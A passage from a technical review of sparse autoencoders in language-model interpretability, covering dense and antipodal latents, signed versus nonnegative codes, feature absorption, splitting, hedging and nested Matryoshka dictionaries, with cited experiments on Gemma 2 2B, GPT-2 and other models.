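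Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are a side effect of training. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran both versions with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE still learned many. Longer training on the original activations did not reduce the number of dense latents.

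This is good evidence that the density comes from the activations, but it does not show that the division into pairs also comes from them. The control is also imperfect, because latents in antipodal pairs span only about half as many dimensions as the same number of unpaired latents but probably account for much more variance. A control that removed equal variance would be more convincing.

Dorrell reports, crediting Sun and colleagues, that the pairs disappear when the SAE uses a signed activation function such as AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ pre-activations with the largest absolute values. This is expected if nonnegativity causes the pairs. The activations vary densely along certain lines, and the nonnegativity constraint makes the SAE use two latents for each line.

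Dorrell also uses the median rule to explain why dense latents are never active on more than half of the tokens, since neither latent of a pair can exceed half when the offset is at the median. However, Sun and colleagues mention earlier reports of latents that are active on more than 50 percent of tokens. They also studied SAEs that limit L0 instead of L1, and an L0 penalty can favor a single latent that is active on 70 percent of inputs, as in the second row of the table above. Dorrell's explanation may still be right in typical cases, because the most common value and the median are the same for a variable with a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution.

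Some pairs clearly track a quantity that varies in both directions. One pair at layer 25 follows the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. The pair's combined activation correlates strongly with the entropy, and removing their direction changes the entropy. Another pair reconstructs most of the first principal component of the activations. Other dense latents respond to the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Not every dense latent belongs to a pair. About 20 percent of the dense latents at layer 25 promote or suppress words that begin with a particular letter, and their antipodality scores vary widely. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

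Antipodal pairs also allow rotations that nonnegative codes can otherwise rule out. Suppose two dense variables $s_1$ and $s_2$ lie along orthogonal directions and each has its own antipodal pair. We can rotate $(s_1, s_2)$ by any angle and split the two new variables into positive and negative parts. The fit stays exact and all four coefficients stay nonnegative. Sparsity may not rule out these rotations either. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, every rotation has the same average L1 norm. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may span the model's dense representations without aligning with them.

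### Letting one latent take both signs

A more direct response is to drop the sign constraint, as AbsTopK does. Zhu and colleagues proposed it because they think nonnegative codes split concepts that naturally have two poles, such as male and female. In one of their examples, two sentences differ only in the words "man" and "woman", and the same latent is positive for one word and negative for the other.

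Zhu and colleagues trained JumpReLU, TopK and AbsTopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity. Its reconstructions also did the least damage to the language model's predictions when substituted for the original activations. The JumpReLU baseline may be weaker than usual because they set its threshold by hand to vary its sparsity.

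They also steered the two larger models toward safer behavior and measured the side effects. In the table, MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and HarmBench measures responses to harmful requests, where higher scores mean safer behavior. Difference-in-means is the supervised method used earlier as a baseline for semi-NMF.

| Model and layer | Test | No steering | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
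|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
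| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |

AbsTopK scored 0.4 to 2.5 points higher than the better of the two nonnegative SAEs in every row, but difference-in-means did better on HarmBench in three of the four settings. The differences are small, and the table does not include variation between runs. A researcher can subtract a nonnegative latent's direction as easily as add it, so steering in two directions does not require signed codes, and any real advantage must come from which directions the SAE learned.

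### Counting the options

A signed dictionary allows more combinations of directions than a nonnegative one of the same size, which complicates such comparisons. With 100 latents and $k = 2$, a nonnegative code can use 4,950 pairs of directions. A signed code can also choose the sign of each active latent, which gives 19,800 combinations. A nonnegative dictionary of 100 antipodal pairs (200 latents) has the same 19,800, plus 100 that use both latents of one pair and are never useful.

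If $E$ is the lowest error that the best codes can reach with at most $k$ active latents, then

$$E^{\text{nonnegative}}_{2m} \le E^{\text{signed}}_m \le E^{\text{nonnegative}}_m.$$

The first inequality holds because a nonnegative dictionary of size $2m$ can contain every signed direction and its opposite. It also holds with trained encoders, because a TopK SAE with encoder rows $w_i$ and $-w_i$ and biases $c_i$ and $-c_i$ selects exactly the latents that AbsTopK would. Signed codes therefore use fewer latents, but they cannot outperform a well-trained nonnegative SAE of twice the size.

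Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much this saves. Their signed SAE builds on the Gated SAE, which decides whether a latent is active separately from how strongly. A latent's coefficient is zero when its gate value lies between a negative and a positive threshold, and takes the matching sign outside that range. If a share $p$ of the features come in exactly opposite pairs, a signed dictionary can replace $H$ nonnegative latents with

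$$H\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right).$$

Each signed latent needs up to three extra parameters. For activations with 2,048 dimensions, the method therefore saves parameters once $p$ exceeds about 0.3 percent.

They compared SAEs with 16,384 signed latents to SAEs with 32,768 nonnegative ones at three sites each in Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At three of the six sites, the smaller signed SAE explained at least as much variance at every sparsity level they could compare. At the other three, it explained less variance, by at most 0.025 in $R^2$. With 64 active latents, the share of dead latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower in the signed SAE than in the nonnegative one.

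The dead latents make the first result less impressive. On the MLP outputs of SmolLM3-3B, with about 121 latents active per token, 83.5 percent of the nonnegative latents were dead, leaving about 5,400 in use, compared with more than 16,000 in the signed SAE. The comparison shows that the signed SAE trains better in this setup, but it doesn't show that one signed latent can replace two nonnegative ones. A synthetic test with known signed variables is closer to the theory, and in that test the signed SAE matched a nonnegative SAE with twice as many latents.

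Signed codes also bring back sign flips. These are mostly harmless, but a researcher can no longer assume that a positive coefficient means a concept is present, and has to examine both the positive and negative coefficients of each latent. Losing the sign constraint on mixing matrices matters more, because only sparsity is then left to determine the dictionary.

### One signed variable or two features

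No factorization, whether by a signed or a nonnegative SAE, can determine whether two opposite directions represent one variable or two features. Suppose that the activations vary along $d$ by a signed amount $s$. They could represent one variable, such as sentiment, or two unrelated features that never occur together, one with direction $d$ and strength $\max(s, 0)$ and the other with direction $-d$ and strength $\max(-s, 0)$. The data matrix is the same in both cases. A signed SAE describes it with one latent and a nonnegative SAE typically uses two, but this difference results from the SAEs' constraints.

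Even if the two features occur together, we can't tell from the activation that there are two. If their strengths are 1 and 0.4, the activation is $0.6d$, exactly as if the first feature occurred alone with strength 0.6. A sparse code will always represent it as the first feature alone.

Neural networks can really store unrelated features in this way. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a standard toy model that compresses 32 independent input features, each zero 95 percent of the time, into 8 dimensions and then reconstructs them:

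$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The model dropped 10 features and represented the other 22, and it placed some of these in opposite directions on the same axis. If features $i$ and $j$ have the directions $w$ and $-w$, the output layer computes

$$\hat x_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top h + b_i), \qquad \hat x_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(-w^\top h + b_j),$$

so it reads the two sides of the axis separately. A later layer that used $w^\top h$ without the ReLU would read a single signed variable from the same hidden vector. The distinction therefore depends on what the inputs mean and how later layers use the axis, neither of which appears in the matrix of activations. In the toy model, a signed latent would merge two features that we know to be separate. For a true signed variable, a nonnegative SAE would make the opposite mistake.

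In language models, we do not know the true features, and the evidence is mixed. In the SAEs of Wieciech and colleagues, between 4 and 77 percent of the signed latents had enough activations of both signs to measure. Those latents used both signs, but their two sides need not be opposites. The researchers also had latents rated blind to method, and rarely found an opposition that one could name, either in these SAEs or in the others they tested. Many signed latents may therefore combine unrelated features, as in the toy model and as Chen and colleagues' argument for nonnegative codes suggests.

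Wieciech and colleagues also found that a single signed latent can steer the model in both directions, whereas a pair of "opposite" nonnegative latents does not. This makes signed latents convenient for interventions. But steering in both directions would also work if the axis held two unrelated features, so the experiment does not show that the model treats the axis as one variable.

Some of the pairs that Sun and colleagues studied are not well described as either one signed variable or two fixed features. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, the active latent of a pair often changes when the topic of the text changes. In one text, one latent seemed to follow facts about a casino and the other the search for a buyer, while in another text the same pair seemed to follow healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model toward each latent and asked a second language model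 which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the answer was "unclear" in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. The model may use such an axis to keep two topics apart, with the text determining what each end stands for.

### Matching directions by absolute cosine

The sign also affects how researchers check whether an SAE has found a known feature. They often find the latent whose direction has the largest absolute cosine with the feature's direction, and count the feature as recovered if that value is above a threshold such as 0.9. A feature and its opposite then match the same latent equally well, so one latent can count as recovering both.

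Bal found that, by this criterion, TopK SAEs with 128 latents and $k = 4$ recovered all 22 of the toy model's features in each of three runs. Bal then set the matched latents to zero and measured the effect on the toy model's output. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents had no effect because they were never active when their feature was present. In a poorly trained SAE, the same was true of 17 of the 22, including matches with an absolute cosine of 0.9998.

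Bal traces the failures in good SAEs to antipodal pairs. The latent with direction $w$ is active for feature $i$ but off when only feature $j$ is present. In the poorly trained SAE, another cause was that latents were not among the $k$ selected to be active. For five antipodal pairs, the matched latent was useless for detecting a feature, but moving the hidden vector along its direction with the correct sign still controlled that feature. This is possible because steering needs only the line through the decoder direction, whereas detection depends on the encoder and its activation function.

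The dictionary may contain the right latent even when the matched latent is inactive. If it contains both $w$ and a slightly less accurate copy of $-w$, matching by absolute cosine assigns both features to $w$. Matching by signed cosine avoids this error for a nonnegative SAE. Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts. Only seven passed the matching criterion, and one of those had an inactive latent. This sample is too small to estimate how common the problem is.

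Absolute cosine can also hide differences between training runs. When Nelson and colleagues replaced TopK with AbsTopK on Pythia-160M, the overlap between supports rose much more than the absolute cosine between matched directions. Antipodal directions could explain part of this difference. If one TopK run learns only $d$ and another learns only $-d$, their absolute cosine is 1, although the two latents are active on different inputs. With AbsTopK, each run can use a single latent for the whole axis, and the supports then agree even if the learned directions have opposite signs.

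## Co-occurring features and composed latents

Two features can be hard to separate because they occur together, even if their directions are orthogonal. Training may produce a *composed latent*, whose direction combines both features. Nonnegative codes can prevent this, but only if the features sometimes occur separately.

### A specific feature that never occurs alone

Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be orthogonal directions of length one. The first stands for a general feature, such as "starts with S", and the second for a specific one, such as "the word *short*". Every token for "short" starts with S, so the data contain $d_1$ and $d_1 + d_2$ but never $d_2$ alone. With the offset at zero, two different dictionaries fit these inputs exactly:

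| Directions | Code of $d_1$ | Code of $d_1 + d_2$ | L0 of $d_1 + d_2$ | L1 of $d_1 + d_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ and $d_2$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| $d_1$ and $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 1.41 |

The composed pair is sparser by both measures, and it is the only way TopK with $k = 1$ can fit the data. But the general latent is off for "short", although the word starts with S. Researchers call this *absorption*, because the specific latent has absorbed the general direction.

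The same thing happens whenever one latent is active only where another is. Suppose latent $j$ is active only on inputs where latent $i$ is active, and let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest ratio $z_i / z_j$ on those inputs. Then

$$z_i' = z_i - \varepsilon z_j, \qquad d_j' = d_j + \varepsilon d_i$$

gives the same reconstructions, and all coefficients stay nonnegative. This is the earlier shear in reverse, and it lowers the total L1 instead of raising it, unless the two directions are identical. So in the exact fit with the lowest L1, no latent's support lies inside another's, even if the true features are nested in this way.

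### When the specific feature also occurs alone

Now add some inputs that consist of $d_2$ alone. The composed pair can rebuild them only as

$$d_2 = (-1)\,d_1 + 1\,(d_1 + d_2).$$

The codes must be nonnegative, so the coefficient cannot be $-1$ and the composed pair no longer fits the data. With signed codes, the composed pair would still fit and would still have a lower total L1 than the separate pair if $d_2$ occurred alone less than 41 percent as often as it occurred with $d_1$.

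The table shows which directions give the exact fit with the lowest L1 for different patterns of occurrence, again with the offset at zero.

| Nonzero inputs in the data | With two latents | With three latents |
|---|---|---|
| $d_1$, $d_2$ | $d_1$, $d_2$ | the same |
| $d_1$, $d_2$, $d_1 + d_2$ | $d_1$, $d_2$ | $d_1$, $d_2$, $d_1 + d_2$ |
| $d_1$, $d_1 + d_2$ | $d_1$, $d_1 + d_2$ | the same |
| $d_1 + d_2$ | $d_1 + d_2$ | the same |

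Two features get separate latents only if each sometimes occurs without the other. This matters more than how strongly they are correlated. In the second row, however, a third latent reintroduces the composed direction. Nonnegativity cannot prevent this, because the third latent needs no negative coefficients.

An SAE does not fit its data exactly, so a few inputs with $d_2$ alone only partly prevent absorption. Suppose we tilt the specific direction by a small angle $\varphi$ (in radians) toward $d_1$. L1 falls by about $\varphi$ on inputs with both features, while the squared error rises by about $\varphi^2$ on inputs with $d_2$ alone. For small enough angles the first effect is larger, so some tilt always lowers the loss. If the features occur together on 10 percent of inputs, $d_2$ occurs alone on 2 percent, and $\lambda = 0.1$, the best tilt is about 12 degrees, compared with 45 degrees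 for full absorption.

### Conditions on pairs of latents

Dorrell derives a condition that every local optimum of the idealized problem must meet, with a finite penalty and a learned offset. For two latents $i$ and $j$ whose directions form an angle $\theta$, it requires

$$\min_{z_i = 0} z_j \ \le\ (1 - \cos\theta)\,\bar z_j\ \le\ \max_{z_i = 0} z_j,$$

where $\bar z_j$ is the average of $z_j$ over all inputs, and the minimum and maximum cover only the inputs on which latent $i$ is off.

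We can derive the right-hand inequality from the reversed shear. If latent $j$ is sometimes active while latent $i$ is off, subtracting $\varepsilon z_j$ from $z_i$ makes some coefficients negative. With a learned offset, we can repair this by adding $\varepsilon \max_{z_i=0} z_j$ to every coefficient of latent $i$ and correcting the offset. To first order, the average L1 then changes by

$$\varepsilon\left(\max_{z_i = 0} z_j - (1 - \cos\theta)\,\bar z_j\right).$$

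If this is negative, mixing the latents lowers the loss. The left-hand inequality comes from the opposite shear in the same way.

If latent $j$ is never active without latent $i$, the maximum is zero, and the condition fails unless the directions are identical. A "Labrador" latent can therefore never coexist with a "dog" latent that is active for all dogs. Correlated features can meet the condition if each is sometimes strong while the other is off, and both are sometimes off at once. If they are never both off, the condition can fail for directions that point partly the same way.

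The full condition involves all the latents at once. Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive categories with orthogonal directions satisfy it, provided that some inputs belong to no category. This explains why absorption is stable, since it turns "dog" and "Labrador" into "Labrador" and "any other dog", which never occur together.

Dorrell also gives a sufficient condition for features that sometimes occur alone and sometimes occur together. For orthogonal directions, it uses the ratio of each feature's average coefficient to its coefficient when it occurs alone. The sum of these ratios over all features but one must not exceed 1, whichever feature is left out. If features are typically as strong with others as they are alone, this sum is the average number of active latents other than the one left out. The guarantee therefore covers codes with about one active latent per input, whereas SAEs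 usually have dozens.

Dorrell tested an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found no violation of the pairwise condition among about 3,700 latents, or 14 million pairs. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French or German Wikipedia, code, or activations from other layers. For example, a latent for French loanwords is rarely active in English text, but on French Wikipedia it was active on every input that activated a latent for "as" or "like". The test supports the theory, but it is weak for rare latents, because they can pass by being active once at average strength while the other latent is off.

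### Absorption in the spelling task

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named absorption and demonstrated it in a toy model. They trained SAEs with four latents on data built from four orthogonal features. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but learned the composed pair when one feature occurred only together with another. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the L1 loss of a ReLU SAE. The proof lets the composed direction be longer than unit length, so the L1 of an input with both features falls from 2 to 1. With unit-length directions it still falls, but only to 1.41.

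In another version, the general feature's strength varied while the specific feature's stayed at 1, and the general latent was weakly active on some inputs with both features. The reversed shear accounts for the reported numbers. With $\varepsilon = 0.78$, the specific latent's coefficient should be $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} = 1.27$, and the general latent's coefficient should be the amount by which the general feature's strength exceeds 0.78.

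| Strength of the general feature | Predicted general latent | Observed general latent | Observed specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1.26 |

Chanin and colleagues call this *partial absorption*. They also found a weaker form when the specific feature occurred alone 5 percent of the time, as expected for an inexact fit.

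To look for absorption in language models, they used the first letter of a word as the feature, because it is easy to verify and is the same for every token for a given word. Their prompts give several words with their first letters and end with a word whose first letter the model has to supply. They trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) for each letter on the activations at that last word, then compared the probes with the latents of the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

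One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for the word itself was active. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the general latent's cosine. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

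Chanin and colleagues then set the coefficient of the "short" latent to zero, and the model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect. The model therefore relied on the part of the composed direction that encodes the letter.

To measure how common this is, they first select the latents that together best detect a letter. They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but for which all these latents are off. They count a word as a case of absorption if one latent clearly has the largest effect on the spelling and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

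Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, since the measure misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the letter together. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because attention has already moved the spelling information to another token. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a variant that covers partial absorption. This variant projects each latent's contribution onto the probe's direction and measures how much comes from latents other than the main ones.

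### Splitting and composition in larger dictionaries

Absorption is related to *splitting*, in which a general latent in a small SAE becomes several specific latents in a larger one. In one Gemma Scope SAE, for example, "starts with L" is split into one latent for uppercase L and another for lowercase l. Chanin and colleagues consider this relatively harmless because the two latents together still detect the letter. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent appears to work, with only scattered exceptions.

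The L1 penalty favors splitting as long as spare latents are available. If an input activates two latents, a new latent that points directly at the reconstruction can replace both with a lower L1 penalty, by the triangle inequality. Dorrell shows that with unlimited latents, there is an optimal dictionary with one direction for each ray from the offset that contains data. Inputs within a distance of about $\lambda$ from the offset need no latent. No SAE is wide enough to reach this limit, but the result implies that adding latents will never produce a final list of features.

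The added latents can also combine independent features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of objects with one of three colors and one of three shapes. Six latents can represent these objects with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active, and if the six directions are orthonormal, L1 falls from 2 to 1.41. In this example, "blue" and "square" each occur without the other, so the composed latents do not depend on one feature always accompanying another.

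Leask and colleagues moved latents between SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching, to find out what larger dictionaries add. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs. They call a latent in the larger SAE *novel* if its cosine with every direction in the smaller one is below a threshold, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2. Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE usually lowered its error, while adding the others usually raised it because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

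Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43 percent) were novel relative to the smallest. Adding them all to the smallest SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10 percent. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE had no similar latent. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain so many novel latents, since 94 percent of latents had a match above the threshold when the SAEs being compared were the same size.

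Leask and colleagues then replaced groups of latents in the smaller SAE with similar latents from the larger one, which almost always lowered L0. Some latents in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, which suggested that they were compositions of those smaller-SAE latents.

They tested this idea with a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on another SAE's dictionary instead of on activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE. For instance, it decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-SAE's directions resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

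The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the larger SAE's directions. In a test of 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's parts and chose the matching latent from five options. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. But the four wrong options were random, so knowing the general topic would often have been enough. Clustering could also account for part of the explained variance. If the latents for many scientists have similar directions, a meta-latent near their average would explain some of the variance even if the individual directions aren't sums of parts.

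*Tree SAE* (2026) uses a cruder indicator. It takes each latent's highest cosine with any other latent and averages these values over the dictionary. Composed latents raise the average. In the example with colors and shapes, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine of 0.5, while the six separate directions have cosines of zero with one another. However, the average is also high if the true features have similar directions.

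### Hedging in small dictionaries

A smaller dictionary would leave less room for splitting and absorption, but it causes a different kind of mixing. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two orthogonal features. In one experiment, the general feature was present on 25 percent of inputs, and the specific feature was present on only a fifth of those. The latent learned a mixture of the two directions, with about a quarter as much weight on the specific one as on the general one.

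The squared error explains the mixture. With the offset at zero, the direction $\cos\varphi\, d_1 + \sin\varphi\, d_2$ captures an average squared length of

$$0.2\cos^2\varphi + 0.05\,(\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi)^2.$$

The maximum is at $\tan 2\varphi = 0.5$, where the specific feature has 0.24 times the weight of the general one. The squared error falls from 0.050 for the pure general direction to 0.038. The latent is active on the same inputs in both cases, so L0 does not change and a stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent the mixing.

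Chanin and colleagues call this *hedging*. In their experiments it also occurred when the two features were merely correlated. A strong L1 penalty prevented it for positively correlated features. For features that tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and the penalty did not help. With two latents, the SAE recovered both correlated features, as the pattern of occurrence predicts. Dorrell's theory gives the same result for nested features. If "Labrador" has no latent of its own, an optimal dictionary has to mix some of its direction into "dog".

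To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had included part of a feature that a new latent now represents, the old latent's direction should move away from the new latent's. They measured how much of each old direction's change lay in the space spanned by the new directions, and subtracted the amount for random directions. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the result was much higher for SAEs with at most 4,096 latents than for wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536 latents.

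The random baseline is probably too easy to exceed. Activations vary more along some directions than others, and both the new latents and the changes to old ones are likely to favor those directions, so we would expect some overlap beyond the random level even without hedging. A single example is easier to interpret. After the researchers added a latent that activated on references to style sheets in web pages, the old latent that changed most in the predicted way was the one for the HTML attribute "rel", which such references use.

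### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained on the sum of the losses of several nested dictionaries. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the input without the others, as must the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary.

In the example with $d_1$ and $d_2$, suppose the innermost dictionary contains only the general latent. If the specific latent has absorbed the general direction, the general latent is off on the input $d_1 + d_2$, and the inner squared error is 2. If the general latent stays active, the error is 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, absorption lowers the L1 penalty by only about 0.06 on that input, so it increases the total loss.

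However, the innermost dictionary is a very small SAE and therefore hedges. Chanin and colleagues conclude that nested dictionaries reduce absorption but increase hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so they propose weighting the inner losses to balance the two effects. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, an inner weight of 0.25 made them nearly cancel.

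They also trained nested SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with inner dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 latents. They weighted each dictionary's loss at a fixed multiple of the next larger dictionary's weight. A multiple of 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and a multiple of 1 gives the standard Matryoshka SAE. They did ten training runs for each setting. A multiple of about 0.75 did better than either extreme on splitting, on detecting concepts with few latents, and on a test of whether removing one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact. It also did well on absorption.

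In one test of removing unwanted concepts, however, higher multiples worked better, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain why. They also show that a single weight cannot always balance every feature. This is expected because both distortions depend on how often the features occur together, which varies from pair to pair.

### Sparsity levels and overlap penalties

Changing the sparsity level helps less. In the example, the composed pair has the lower L1 for every positive $\lambda$, so lowering $\lambda$ weakens the incentive for absorption but does not reverse it. In the spelling task, Chanin and colleagues found that latents in very sparse SAEs failed to activate on many words with the right letter, while latents in less sparse SAEs activated on many words with the wrong letter. The best results came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second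 half, but no SAE matched the linear probe at any sparsity level.

One could also penalize latents for having similar directions. The composed pair has a cosine of 0.71 and the separate pair has a cosine of zero, so even a small penalty on the squared cosine would favor the separate pair over full absorption. Partial absorption would remain, because a small tilt $\varphi$ lowers L1 in proportion to $\varphi$ but raises the penalty only in proportion to $\varphi^2$. The penalty would also push apart the latents for features whose true directions are similar, as the directions of related words may be.

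A penalty that compares only latents with large pre-activations on the same input, like the one Nelson and colleagues use, may miss absorption. The general latent's pre-activation can be zero on the inputs where the specific latent is active, so the penalty might never compare the two.

### When a composed latent is a legitimate unit

There is a reasonable case for accepting composed latents. If $d_2$ never occurs without $d_1$, the activations contain no evidence that $d_2$ alone is a unit of the model. The network may store all its information about the word "short", including the spelling, as a single vector, and one latent for that vector describes the data with fewer active latents than separate ones would. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique set of basic units exists, and recommend choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task. In their tests, dictionary size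 affected how accurately the single best latent detected a concept, and the effect differed between data sets.

Interventions can provide evidence that is missing from the activations. For example, ablating the "short" latent affected spelling through the direction that also encodes the letter in other words, so later layers evidently use that part by itself. For this task, "starts with S" is a unit even where the SAE has no active latent for it. A similar experiment could remove the "German" part of the Einstein latent and check whether the model's predictions about language and nationality change while those about physics stay the same. If removing any part disturbed all the predictions equally, that would support treating the latent as a single unit.

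We can also test a dictionary on new combinations of features. Suppose we train on all the colored shapes except blue squares. A dictionary with separate latents for colors and shapes can still rebuild a blue square exactly, but one with a latent for each of the eight other combinations would need negative coefficients to cancel the unwanted colors and shapes, and these are not allowed. If the six color and shape directions are orthonormal, its best nonnegative code leaves a third of the blue square's squared length unexplained. This test works only for features that can occur in new combinations, so we cannot use it to separate "short" from its first letter.

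The right choice also depends on the use. A composed latent can conveniently summarize what the model represents about Einstein. But absorption is a serious problem for a monitor that has to detect every instance of a general property, such as deception, because the latent for that property may be inactive in cases that have a more specific latent.
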